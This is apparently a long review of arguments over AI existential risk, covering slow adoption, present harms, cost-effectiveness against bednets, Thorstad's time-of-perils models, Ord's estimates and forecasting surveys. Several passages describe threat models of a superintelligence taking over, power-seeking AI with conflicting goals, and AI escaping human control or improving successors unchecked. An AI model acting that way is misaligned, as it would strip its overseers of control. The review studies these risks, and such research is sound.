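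Narayanan and Kapoor expect the transformation to take decades. Companies have to turn a new method into useful products, people have to learn to use them, and organisations have to change how they work. Better models do not remove these obstacles. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they point out that the share of American doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% to 12% in a year. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason at length before answering, less than 1% of its users used them on any given day. But usage rose dramatically once ChatGPT began to choose the model automatically, so a better product can sometimes remove an obstacle quickly.

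AI has become much more capable since then. Narayanan and Kapoor expected slow effects even if capabilities advanced rapidly, so this alone does not count against them. The better test is what has happened in places that use AI heavily, and software companies fit their view fairly well. In a note in September 2026, Narayanan wrote that AI now writes nearly all the code at many companies, but that they still need engineers and release software only moderately faster. It is unclear whether the people who use the software are any better off. This evidence is less informative about much stronger AI, which might be able to reorganise a company as well as write its code.

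Slow adoption would not prevent misuse, since a criminal can use AI to attack a hospital without first reorganising a business. In *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan therefore argue instead that society can build up its defences. For years, free software has found security flaws on a scale that no human could match. Attackers and defenders could both use it, but defenders had better access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to help schools, hospitals and power grids test their defences in the same way. They also want suppliers to screen orders for synthetic biology more carefully, because making a biological weapon takes materials and practical skill as well as information.

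They call this approach resilience and prefer it to restricting what AI companies can release. Models that anyone can download are only months behind the best ones, so a restriction would gain little time unless governments also controlled open models and perhaps research. If somebody then found a much cheaper way to train models, a country that had relied on restrictions would have few other defences. In the 1990s, the American government tried to limit access to encryption because it might help criminals. Court rulings and executive action later rolled the limits back, and online banking now depends on encryption.

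This case is weakest on who would build the defences. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that resilience requires many agencies to work well together, and that the US federal government is not known for this and has done little so far. They want it to improve, but if it doesn't, that is a reason to doubt that ordinary institutions will adapt in time.

Resilience also works best against disasters that people survive. Koçak and colleagues found disagreement on this point between two computer scientists, Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy. Both regard human extinction as unacceptable, but LeCun argues that countermeasures have followed every technological breakthrough, while Yampolskiy argues that an existential catastrophe would leave no second chance.

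The hardest case for the "normal technology" view is an AI company that uses AI to build better AI. Such a company can use a new model in its own research almost immediately, without waiting for hospitals or governments to change. In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor thought the field was nowhere close to AI that could improve itself, and that such an AI would still face obstacles in the outside world. But they acknowledged in a footnote to their guide that they were more likely to be wrong if somebody built one. By July 2026, in *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan was describing the framework as correct unless there is a break with past trends, for example through self-improvement, a possibility he said people should take seriously.

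Narayanan expects that even when AI can do every well-defined task in a job, people will still do the hard-to-specify work between those tasks. He thinks this keeps people in control of AI research. AI developing AI without people could remove that control, so he would rather regulate that process than how much computing power a company uses. This brings him quite close to Amodei, who also worries about AI improving its successors faster than people can check them.

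Much of the remaining disagreement is about speed. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, observes that people who expect superintelligence soon are making one claim about where AI is heading and another about how fast it will get there. Somebody could agree about the direction but expect the change to take 30 years. On that view, governments would still need to prepare, though they would have more time to do it.

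### Whether talk of extinction crowds out present harms

The complaint about distraction concerns politics as much as risk. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, says that safety concerns "completely hijacked" public and policy discussion of AI in September 2026, and that this has happened at least once a year since an open letter called for a pause in 2023. Sinha thinks that both people who fear AI and people who promote it misdirect public concern when they talk about superintelligence.

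The objection is most convincing where time and money are fixed. A committee that spends a month on superintelligence has a month less to deal with an algorithm that wrongly stops people's benefits. Companies might also prefer that lawmakers focus on future systems, since a law about those may cost them less than one about the products they sell today.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether warnings about existential risk distract the public from AI's present harms (*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, 2025). In three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total, people read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms such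 as bias. Overall, participants were much more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

These experiments are good evidence that people can worry about both. They cannot show what happens to budgets, laws or research agendas, because a participant can call two problems serious without choosing between them, while a funder with one grant to give has to choose. Reading a few headlines is also different from years of news coverage. A better test of the political claim would compare the bills legislators pass and the projects funders support before and after a surge of interest in extinction risk.

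Experience in the United States is some evidence against the strongest version of the objection. Kapoor and Narayanan say they have yet to see concrete federal action even on measures that both sides support, such as transparency rules and audits. If Congress doesn't pass even the laws both sides want, talk of extinction is probably not the main obstacle. It could still matter in a university department or charity, where a new post on one subject often means one fewer on another.

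### Whether the money does more good elsewhere

Greaves and MacAskill used an estimate that bednets save a life for about $4,000, and the charity evaluator GiveWell also puts the figure for its top charities at a few thousand dollars per life saved. An equivalent figure for AI depends on how much a given amount of spending lowers the risk.

The simplest comparison between reducing AI risk and buying bednets leaves out future generations. Suppose an AI catastrophe would kill all eight billion people now alive, and every death counts equally, no matter when it happens. If $1 billion lowers the chance of catastrophe by one in 100,000, as Greaves and MacAskill guess, it saves 80,000 lives in expectation, at $12,500 each. Bednets would then be about three times as cost-effective.

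The table repeats the calculation with other assumptions. The first row uses the effect that Jones's baseline implies for the first billion dollars. The third keeps Greaves and MacAskill's guess that $1 billion removes 1% of the risk, but replaces their 0.1% risk with Ord's estimate of 10%. The last column adds Greaves and MacAskill's smallest estimate of the number of future lives, 10¹⁴.

| Fall in risk from $1 billion | Cost per life, counting people now alive | Cost per life, counting 10¹⁴ future lives |
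|---|---|---|
| 1 in 9 million | $1.1 million | $90 |
| 1 in 100,000 | $12,500 | $1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $125 | 1 cent |
| Bednets, for comparison | $4,000 | $4,000 |

If only people now alive count, the result depends mainly on how far the money lowers the risk. AI safety does better than bednets if $1 billion lowers the risk by more than one in 32,000. That is about 0.03% of a 10% risk, or about 3% of a 0.1% risk. Other adjustments matter much less. For example, bednets mostly save young children, who might have 60 years left, compared with an average of about 40 for everyone alive, but this changes the comparison by a factor of only 1.5.

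Counting future lives makes AI safety cheaper in every row, though some philosophers and economists dispute whether so many lives are at stake. However many future people are counted, the spending is not worthwhile if it achieves nothing or helps companies build dangerous systems sooner.

A donor who accepts Thorstad's argument and cuts their estimate of the risk to a tenth should also multiply the cost per life by ten, if the money still removes the same share of the risk. In the third row, that raises the cost from $125 to $1,250 for people now alive, which is still less than the cost of saving a life with bednets. In the second row, it raises the cost to $125,000.

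The quality of the evidence is a separate reason to prefer bednets. Researchers have tested them in randomised trials, whereas every figure for AI in the table rests on a guess. A donation to AI safety is also very unlikely to make a difference. On Greaves and MacAskill's guess, $4,000 has a one-in-25-billion chance of preventing a catastrophe. A donor who cares only about expected value can ignore this, but many people want to be fairly confident that their money will help somebody. They could reasonably choose bednets even if they thought AI safety did more good in expectation.

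### Where the two sets of concerns overlap

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh questions whether present harms and existential risk are separate problems. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), she contrasts a "decisive" catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligence, with an "accumulative" one. In an accumulative catastrophe, harms such as manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption gradually weaken society until a shock it could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse. For example, a cyberattack on the power grid would be more dangerous in a country where people no longer believed official announcements.

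If Kasirzadeh is right, some people who work on disinformation or job losses are also reducing existential risk. These harms would probably make a crisis worse, but it is harder to show that they could make a collapse permanent, since societies have recovered from wars, famines and long dictatorships. Some present harms also have little to do with collapse. A biased hiring program can be very unfair to the people it rejects without making civilisation more fragile, and their complaints should be taken seriously even if they have no link to extinction.

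People can agree on policies without settling which harms should come first. An independent auditor with access to a model can check it both for bias and for its ability to help make a pathogen. Legal protection for outside researchers who test models helps with both kinds of work. A hospital with secure computers is safer whether the attacker is a criminal or an AI. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue for many kinds of defence against AI risks, with alignment as one part and resilience at the centre.

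The conflict is sharper over open models. Keeping a powerful model private might deny criminals a dangerous tool for some months, but it also leaves researchers and small companies dependent on a few large firms. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that drastic measures to control superintelligence would make matters much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology, because they expect such a technology to cause harms such as inequality. If AI could instead escape human control, releasing a dangerous model might do far more harm, and nobody could recall the copies.

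Slowing AI would also delay any benefits it could bring to people who are ill or poor today. Even institutions that work on both present harms and existential risk have limited staff, so an auditor who spends a month testing whether a model can help make a pathogen cannot spend that month checking how it treats job applicants.

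## How much a reduction in existential risk is worth

Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, argues that if humanity faces a high risk of extinction in every century, saving it from one danger achieves less, because it will probably not last long anyway. Most people who object to putting existential risk first instead think the danger is smaller than its advocates believe. Thorstad grants his opponents' use of expected value and their assumption that every future life counts.

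### The same risk in every century

Ord devised the model behind this argument, and Thomas Adamczewski, writing as Sittler (2018), in *The expected value of the long-term future*, developed it. The model assumes that each century humanity survives is worth the same amount, *v*, that the risk of extinction in every century is *r*, and that nothing after extinction has any value. The chance of surviving one century is 1 − *r*, the chance of surviving two is (1 − *r*)², and so on. Adding up the centuries gives:

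value of the future = *v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*) / *r*

If the risk is 20% a century, the future is worth only 4*v*. If it is 0.1%, the future is worth 999*v*.

Suppose somebody removes a fraction *f* of this century's risk and leaves later risks alone. The chance of surviving this century rises by *f* × *r*. Surviving it is worth *v* for the century itself plus *v*(1 − *r*)/*r* for everything afterwards, which comes to *v*/*r*. The gain is therefore:

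*f* × *r* × *v*/*r* = *f* × *v*

The starting level of risk cancels out of the calculation, so halving this century's risk is worth half a century of human life whether the risk falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%. Even eliminating this century's risk entirely is worth only one century.

When measured in percentage points, a reduction in risk is worth less if the risk is higher. One percentage point is worth 0.01 × *v*/*r*, which is 0.05*v* (five years of the world as it is now) if the risk is 20% a century, and *v* (a hundred years) if it is 1%. Bostrom thought a percentage point was worth a delay of over ten million years, but he assumed that a surviving civilisation would last for billions of years. Thorstad concludes that high estimates of risk, which people usually treat as a reason to work on prevention, can weaken the case for it.

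Sittler prefers to measure reductions as fractions of the existing risk, because removing a percentage point is probably much harder when only one or two remain. He reports Ord's view that no level of risk makes reducing it especially valuable, because there is little future to save when the risk is high and little risk to remove when it is low. Ord also thought that halving the risk might require people to give up new technologies or live under much stronger surveillance, so a gain of half a century is not out of proportion to the effort.

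Even a tiny risk adds up over a long future. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* gives the example of a 0.001% risk every thousand years, which leaves humanity about one chance in 22,000 of lasting a billion years. People often leave out the risk after this century and simply multiply the value of a vast future by the reduction in this century's risk.

*High risk, low reward*, a later version of Thorstad's paper, allows for later centuries being worth more than this one. If humanity spreads through space in every direction, the volume it occupies might grow with the cube of time. If the value of each century grows as fast, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth about 60*v* at a constant risk of 20% per century, and about 75 million *v* at 0.2%. Growth can therefore make prevention enormously valuable, but mainly for people who think the risk is low.

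Thorstad also doubts that the population will keep growing, because birth rates fall as countries get richer. In a discussion started by Mathers's *Is There Actually a Standard or Convincing Response to David Thorstad's Criticisms* (2025), Greenblatt replied that some people want to create vast numbers of digital minds and that no clear group opposes them. He also expects natural selection to raise birth rates eventually.

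### If the danger soon passes

Reducing existential risk is worth far more if the risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level and stay there. Thorstad calls this the time of perils hypothesis, borrowing a phrase from the astronomer Carl Sagan. If the risk falls to 0.01% per century after this one, surviving this century is worth 10,000*v*. Reducing this century's risk by one percentage point is then worth 100*v*, or 2,000 times as much as it would be if a risk of 20% per century continued forever.

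Here, a high risk this century strengthens the case for prevention. Removing a tenth of a 20% risk is worth 200*v*, compared with 10*v* for removing a tenth of a 1% risk. High risk in *later* centuries is what makes prevention less valuable, so Thorstad's conclusion holds only for people who expect the danger to last.

The table shows the value of removing a tenth of this century's existential risk, assuming the risk is 20% per century until the danger passes. Most of the figures are Thorstad's, and the first column applies his formula to a danger that ends after this century.

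| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 1 century | 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2*v* | 1.6*v* | 0.9*v* | 0.4*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.1% | 20*v* | 16*v* | 8.3*v* | 2.8*v* | 0.4*v* |
| 0.01% | 200*v* | 160*v* | 82*v* | 26.9*v* | 3*v* |

Thorstad compares this to a person with a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts a weekend, it makes sense for them to spend a lot on staying alive. If it lasts a year, they will almost certainly die whatever they do, and might as well enjoy the time they have.

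The later risk also has to be extremely low. Ord puts the risk from all natural causes, such as asteroids and volcanoes, at about 0.01% over the next century. To reach the bottom row of the table, humanity would have to remove almost all the risk it creates for itself.

### Why the risk might fall

Whether that is plausible depends partly on where the risk comes from. Sittler describes two possibilities. If a few causes, such as pandemics and wars between great powers, account for most of the danger, then a civilisation that had survived for a thousand centuries would probably have dealt with them, and its risk would be low. But discovery might be like drawing balls from an urn, as Bostrom suggests, where any new technology could be the one that destroys us. If there is always another technology to discover, the risk never goes away. Even if the number is finite, 500 technologies with a 1%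 risk each would leave humanity less than a 1% chance of surviving them all.

Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser, but Thorstad finds this too vague to support a 2,000-fold fall in risk, from 20% to 0.01%. For example, a more united world would take extinction more seriously, because no country could leave the problem to others. But India and China each already contain more than 15% of the world's people, so uniting everyone would give either of them less than seven times as much reason to act.

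The most important argument for people worried about AI is that an aligned superintelligence would end the danger. Thorstad mentions it in a footnote but sets it aside as too difficult to settle in one paper. Matthew Rendall takes it up in *Extinction risk and longtermism* (2024). He points out that the risk from superintelligence may come only once, when people build it, whereas the risk of nuclear war continues for as long as the weapons exist. Superintelligence might also turn out to be impossible, in which case it would pose no risk. And if a benign superintelligence gained a permanent advantage over its competitors, it might be able to prevent every other catastrophe.

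This is a serious gap in Thorstad's case, since many of his opponents expect superintelligence this century. But the argument requires more than an AI that does what its developers want. Someone or something would also have to keep dangerous technologies under control for millions of years. MacAskill worries about this kind of permanent power because it could also lock in bad values. If many aligned AIs belonged to rival countries, they might speed up the discovery of new weapons without making anyone safe.

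Space settlement is a weaker reason to expect the danger to pass soon. People on several planets would be much safer from asteroids, but Ord estimates that natural risks make up less than a thousandth of the total. Thorstad doubts that a superintelligence able to take over Earth would be stopped by a few colonists on Mars. Settlements around distant stars might have years of warning, but they probably won't exist for millennia. If the risk stays at 20% a century, humanity has only an 11% chance of surviving the next ten centuries.

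### Whether richer societies buy more safety

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) shows how a society could become safer as it got richer, even if every new technology made the world more dangerous. In their model, a planner decides how much consumption to give up for safety. When people are poor, they get a lot out of extra consumption, so the planner accepts the risk. As they get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose by dying, so the planner gives up more consumption for safety. The risk therefore rises for a while and then falls.

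If each doubling of consumption adds less welfare than the one before, the risk falls fast enough to give humanity some chance of surviving indefinitely. Otherwise, catastrophe is eventually certain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think the economic evidence favours the first case. In their example, the yearly risk is about 0.1% today and peaks around the middle of this century, and humanity has a 65% chance of avoiding catastrophe for good. The planner discounts the future at 2% a year, so this result does not require much concern for distant generations.

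Thorstad criticised an earlier version of the model, in which consumption caused the risk. He pointed out that most of the danger from AI and engineered pathogens comes from new technology, not from how much people consume. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say the current version answers his criticism, because in it technology raises the risk directly.

Another of his objections, that safety technology can itself be dangerous, is harder to answer. A system that can push an asteroid away from Earth could also push one towards it, so Ord thinks developing such a system would be a bad idea. The model assumes that society can always lower the risk by keeping its consumption fixed and spending all the gains from new technology on safety. That assumption would be false if some technology had no good defence at any price.

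The model also assumes that the planner makes the best choice. Real governments have been slow to pay for safety, and a lecture published by the Australian Treasury (2026) argues that both governments and markets are likely to spend too little on it, partly because it is a public good. Companies may do worse. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026) presents an economic model in which firms race to build AGI once the market is large enough, even when they expect racing to leave them worse off. Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore give good reason to think that richer people will want more safety, but weaker reason to think that they will get it in time.

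In their model, if dangerous technologies already exist, halting technological progress leaves humanity exposed to them forever, which makes an eventual catastrophe certain. In a 2025 version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that the rate of progress that minimises total risk is typically above zero and may be high. This finding concerns technology as a whole, and they accept that if the danger comes from developing a technology, as it may with AI, going faster can either raise or lower the total risk.

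### How sure one has to be

In 2022 Thorstad called the time of perils hypothesis "probably false", but in the later version of his paper he says only that the arguments for it are inconclusive. Even a hypothesis that is probably false can greatly affect how much a reduction in existential risk is worth.

Suppose the risk is 20% this century. If there is a 10% chance that it then falls to 0.01%, and a 90% chance that it stays at 20% forever, a percentage point is worth:

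0.01 × (0.1 × 10,000*v* + 0.9 × 5*v*) ≈ 10*v*

That is 200 times its value if the danger is certain to continue. With a 1% chance that the danger passes, a percentage point is still worth about 1*v*. Rendall thinks 5% or 10% is a reasonable estimate of the chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival. When a commenter asked why not 0.5%, he replied that this was his subjective judgement, but that he felt fairly confident 0.5% was too low.

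Thorstad's model therefore weakens the case for reducing existential risk more for people who are sure the risk will stay high than for people who don't know whether it will. It seems hard to be 99.9% sure of anything about the next thousand centuries.

### What changes the answer most

In *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, a report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, Muñoz Morán compared 20 versions of the model, combining four patterns of risk with five ways the value of each year might grow. The table gives some of his results for an action that removes one ten-thousandth of the risk for five years. It measures the benefit in time, with each year worth as much as a year of the world as it was in 2023.

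| Pattern of risk | Value stays constant | Value grows with the square of time | Value grows with the cube of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 4 hours | 9 days | 4 months |
| Falls gradually | 5 hours | 12 days | 7 months |
| High for one period, then low | 3 days | 182 years | 55,000 years |
| High for two separate periods | 3 days | 147 years | 44,000 years |

The largest figure is about 100 million times the smallest. A time of perils makes the action only 18 times as valuable if later years are worth no more than this one, but over 100,000 times as valuable if their value grows with the cube of time. A second dangerous period reduces the value by only about a fifth.

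The value of an action also depends on how long it keeps reducing the risk. Extending its effect from five years to 50 makes it about ten times as valuable. Muñoz Morán suspects that few actions reduce the risk for longer than that, because politics and technology change and somebody else might have done the same thing later.

These figures depend on inputs he chose without much evidence. Even in safe periods, he assumes a risk of about 0.01% a year, or 1% a century, which gives humanity almost no chance of lasting another million years. Assuming a much safer future would make the numbers in the last two rows far larger.

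### Whether our influence lasts

Saving a long future is worth less if something later undoes the effect. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney asks whether our ability to influence the future shrinks faster than the amount at stake grows as we look further ahead. In one of his models, humanity settles the stars, but each year brings some chance of an event that cancels the difference people make today. This could be a later extinction, or the rise of another civilisation that would have filled the gap if humans had died out.

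A simpler calculation leaves out space settlement and assumes there are always eight billion people. On Greaves and MacAskill's guess about AI safety, a $4,000 donation adds about a third of a year of life, in expectation, for every year its effect lasts. The same money spent on bednets saves someone who might have 60 years left. AI safety therefore does more good if its effect lasts more than about 190 years on average. If the effect is much smaller, as Jones's spending model implies, it would have to last about 17,000 years.

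In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord responds to the worry that the effects of an action fade over time. He argues that existential catastrophes are a special case because they could happen in our own time, humanity could not recover from them, and people can prevent them by acting together. A donor does not need to predict the politics of the year 3000 to see that extinction before then would matter. This is a good answer to the worry, unless another catastrophe follows a century later.

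Tarsney concludes that the case for focusing on the far future looks strong if people simply maximise expected value, but that on some views of the world it depends heavily on very small probabilities. For example, if the effect of a donation has a 99% chance of lasting 1,000 years and a 1% chance of lasting a million, it lasts about 11,000 years on average, and more than 90% of that average comes from the unlikely case.

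### Tiny probabilities of vast value

If a 1% chance can dominate the calculation, so can a much smaller one. Given a choice between saving a million lives for certain and a one-in-a-trillion-trillion chance of saving 10⁴⁰ lives, someone who maximises expected value would take the gamble. Philosophers call this fanaticism. Most people find it absurd, and it could lead a donor to fund whichever cause was said to save the most lives, however unlikely it was to succeed.

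It is surprisingly hard to avoid, though. Suppose you can either save 1,000 lives for certain or take a 99% chance of saving 10,000. Taking the chance seems better, and so does each further trade that multiplies the lives saved by ten and the chance of success by 0.99. But after 2,000 such trades, the chance of saving anyone is less than one in 500 million. To avoid that result, you have to refuse one of the trades, even though its terms are the same as those you accepted.

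The case for reducing existential risk may not need such extreme gambles. A single donor is very unlikely to prevent a catastrophe, just as a single voter is very unlikely to decide an election, but governments and large movements can have a much bigger effect. Shulman and Thornley's package, for example, would cut the risk by at least a tenth of a percentage point. Rendall's 5–10% chance of a long and safe future is not tiny either. Someone who ignored every possibility below one in a thousand could still accept both figures and think prevention very valuable.

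They would have more trouble with the largest estimates of future lives, which come mostly from unlikely futures. They would also have to decide what to do about infinite value. Muñoz Morán found that prevention has finite value in all 20 of his scenarios, but this is because the risk never falls to zero. Thorstad adds that humans can probably reach only a finite part of the universe.

### Not knowing whether an action helps

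A donor might agree that the future matters enormously and still have no idea how to improve it. Philosophers call this problem cluelessness. In mild cases it is harmless because the possibilities cancel out. For example, helping a stranger across the road might lead to the birth of a tyrant, but it might just as easily prevent one. The problem is harder when there are serious reasons on both sides and no clear way to weigh them.

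It seems hard to tell whether some AI safety work will lower existential risk or raise it. Research that makes a model easier to control might prevent a takeover, but it might also help a company release a stronger model sooner. Suppose a project has a 51% chance of lowering the risk by some amount and a 49% chance of raising it by the same amount. Its expected benefit is only a fiftieth of that of a project certain to lower the risk by that amount. If the two chances are swapped, the project is expected to do harm.

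In the discussion that Mathers started, Trammell argued that donors need only one action with clearly good long-term effects, and that watching for asteroids is such an action. Nobody seriously thinks watching for asteroids makes a collision more likely. Thorstad accepts that asteroid monitoring may qualify but regards it as a special case. Another participant added that if the risk from AI is as high as many people believe, telescopes might be useful for only about three decades before AI either ends humanity or monitors asteroids better than they do.

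Asteroid monitoring shows that people are not clueless about everything, but it doesn't show that they know what to do about AI, which is where most of the proposed spending would go. Cluelessness also affects the alternatives. Saving a child from malaria changes the size of the next generation and the growth of the local economy, and nobody knows what effects those changes will have in 500 years. Someone who counts the far future can't escape the problem by giving to bednets, but they can look for work that is unlikely to backfire, such as monitoring wastewater for new pathogens.

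### Which positions depend on the danger passing

If the time of perils hypothesis is false and the risk stays near 20% a century, the claim that existential risk matters vastly more than anything else fails. Greaves and MacAskill's smallest estimate of 10¹⁴ future lives equals 10,000 centuries with ten billion people in each. At a constant 20% risk, surviving this century would lead to about five more centuries on average, or 50 billion lives. Their $100 donation to AI safety would then save 0.05 lives instead of 100. That is still twice as many as $100 spent on bednets would save, but using Jones's figure, the AI safety donation would save fewer than 0.001.

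Maxipok would also be a poor guide, because making life about 6% better for a single century would do as much good as removing a percentage point of risk. The case for trajectory change would also be weaker, since a better constitution or a fairer division of space is useful only while somebody is there to benefit, and so would the case for investing money for centuries.

The case for reducing existential risk for the sake of people alive today survives Thorstad's argument. Shulman and Thornley's package passes their cost-benefit test without counting anyone in the distant future, and the baseline of Jones's model gives future generations no weight. Bostrom's launch dates for people now alive do not depend on what happens in a million years either. *High risk, low reward* accepts that some work on existential risk may be worth its cost for people alive today, and that Thorstad's argument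 does little to challenge this. Whether work on AI risk is worth its cost to them depends on how likely a catastrophe is in the next few decades and how much the spending reduces that risk.

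## How large the risk from AI is beside other risks

In *The Precipice*, Ord estimated the chance that each major danger will cause an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years. He ranked AI as the most likely cause, and people who work on existential risk have used his ranking ever since.

| Danger | Ord's 2020 estimate |
|---|---|
| AI with goals that conflict with ours | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
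| Human-caused dangers nobody has foreseen | 1 in 30 |
| Other human-caused dangers, such as permanent tyranny | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Asteroids, volcanoes and other natural disasters | 1 in 10,000 |
| All of these together | 1 in 6 |

Nuclear war ranks low because Ord counts only catastrophes from which humanity never recovers. He put the chance of a full-scale nuclear war at about 5% and the chance that nuclear war causes such a catastrophe at 0.1%, which implies that humanity would eventually recover from about 49 in 50 full-scale nuclear wars.

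### How Ord reached his numbers

Our species has lasted for about 2,000 centuries, which is good evidence that natural disasters are unlikely to kill everyone in any given century. If the risk were 1% a century, our chance of surviving that long would have been about one in 500 million. If the risk were 0.01% a century, our chance of surviving would have been about 82%.

There is no such record for AI, so Ord began with what researchers expected. *Superintelligent, Amoral, and Out of Control* (2020), which *Nautilus* extracted from his book, cites a 2016 survey of leading AI researchers. On average, they gave a 50% chance that by 2061 AI would do every task better and more cheaply than people. Ord put the chance of such AI arriving within a century at about one in two. His overall estimate of a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe from AI then implies a one-in-five chance if such AI arrives.

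The one in five is Ord's own judgement, based on the argument that an AI with the wrong goals would have reason to seek power. In the same survey, 70% of researchers broadly agreed with a similar argument. But the median researcher put the chance that such AI would turn out "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" at only 5%. With that figure, Ord's calculation gives a total risk of one in 40, which would put AI slightly behind engineered pandemics.

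Ord warned that each of his estimates could easily be three times too high or too low, so the true figures might be 3% for AI and 10% for engineered pandemics. He also thought that someone who put the risk from AI at one in 100 should still treat it as a key global priority, though if they accepted his other estimates, they would worry about engineered pandemics first.

### Whether he has changed them

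In *The Precipice Revisited*, almost four years after the book came out, Ord reviewed four of the risks. He gave no new figures and said none of the old ones had changed much.

He thought the risk from climate change had fallen. Emissions were heading well below the worst scenario, and climate scientists had become more confident that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would not cause extreme warming. When a reader pointed out that scientists now also expect serious harm at lower temperatures, he agreed that "mixed" might be a better summary. He thought nuclear risk had risen, because Russia had invaded Ukraine, the last treaty limiting American and Russian warheads was close to expiring, and the largest funder of work on nuclear peace had pulled out.

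He thought some developments had lowered the risks from pandemics and AI and others had raised them. Scientists had developed Covid-19 vaccines within a year, when most experts had expected it to take at least two, but governments spent little on preparing for the next pandemic. Language models had learned much about human values from their training text, but the problem of making them care about those values remained. Governments had begun to take AI risk seriously, but the world's largest companies had started racing to develop AI.

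Ord's calculation also depends on the chance that AI surpasses people this century, which now looks higher than one in two. If that chance is 90% and the one-in-five figure stays the same, the total risk is 18%. In July 2026 he told Wiblin that he wanted a moratorium on superintelligence because humanity had not established the safety or the legitimacy needed to build it.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

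Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, tested whether people who disagree about these risks could persuade each other. Their tournament ran from June to October 2022, with 89 experts and 80 superforecasters. Participants made forecasts alone, discussed them within their own group of experts or superforecasters, discussed them again in mixed teams, and then looked at another team's reasoning. The organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. Since nobody can check a forecast about 2100 for decades, they also rewarded participants for predicting what the others would say.

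The table gives the median answers for the period up to 2100. A catastrophe here means more than a tenth of humanity dies within five years, and extinction means fewer than 5,000 people are left. The experts for each danger specialise in it.

| Danger | Catastrophe: superforecasters | Catastrophe: experts | Extinction: superforecasters | Extinction: experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.1% | 12% | 0.38% | 3% |
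| Nuclear war | 4% | 8% | 0.07% | 0.55% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 3% | 0.01% | 1% |
| All causes | 9% | 20% | 1% | 6% |

The experts and the superforecasters both ranked AI as the most likely cause of extinction. The experts also ranked it as the most likely cause of a catastrophe, but the superforecasters ranked nuclear war first.

Four months of discussion hardly changed either group's mind. One explanation Karger and colleagues consider is that people look for evidence that supports their existing view when nobody is likely to prove them wrong. According to a summary on the Longterm Wiki, participants who were better at predicting other people's answers tended to give lower estimates of risk. This gives the sceptics some support, though someone can understand what others think without knowing who is right.

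The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, tried again in April and May 2023 with 11 people who were sceptical of AI risk and 11 who were worried about it. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 went from 0.1% to 0.12%, and the worried group's went from 25% to 20%. The groups were much closer on the chance of a wider range of terrible outcomes over the next thousand years, which the sceptics put at 30% and the worried group at 40%. Much of their disagreement therefore seems to be about how soon AI could become dangerous enough to cause such outcomes.

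### How the tournament's short-term forecasts have fared

The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* checks forecasts on the 38 of 172 questions that now have answers. Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the outcomes that occurred, compared with 24.6% for experts. One of these outcomes was an AI system reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%.

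The other results don't support the conclusion that the experts are also right about extinction. Across all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both expected too much progress in green technology. The typical forecaster did no better than simply predicting that nothing would change. People who made accurate short-term forecasts were no more or less worried about the long-term risks than people who made poor ones.

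The errors on AI do weaken one reason for scepticism, the belief that powerful AI is far away. Someone who thought the risk by 2100 was low for that reason should now think it is higher. These results are less informative for people who already expected powerful AI but thought humans would keep control of it.

### What AI researchers think

In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues carried out a much larger survey of 2,778 people who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. They have since published the results in a journal. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that 1,321 of the respondents answered a question about the chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer was 5%. The mean was much higher, at 16.2%, because a minority gave very large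 probabilities.

The wording affected the answers. When Grace and colleagues asked other researchers about the same outcome resulting from people's *inability to control* advanced AI, the median was 10% rather than 5%. If both groups had the same beliefs, the second median should have been no higher than the first, because losing control is only one way AI could cause extinction. The more specific question may have brought a clear story to mind. Adding a hundred-year limit to the original question left the median at 5%.

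Answers about dates depended even more on how the question was worded. Researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every *task* by 2047, but at every *occupation* only by 2116, even though occupations are made up of tasks. An estimate of risk could be very different depending on which date it starts from.

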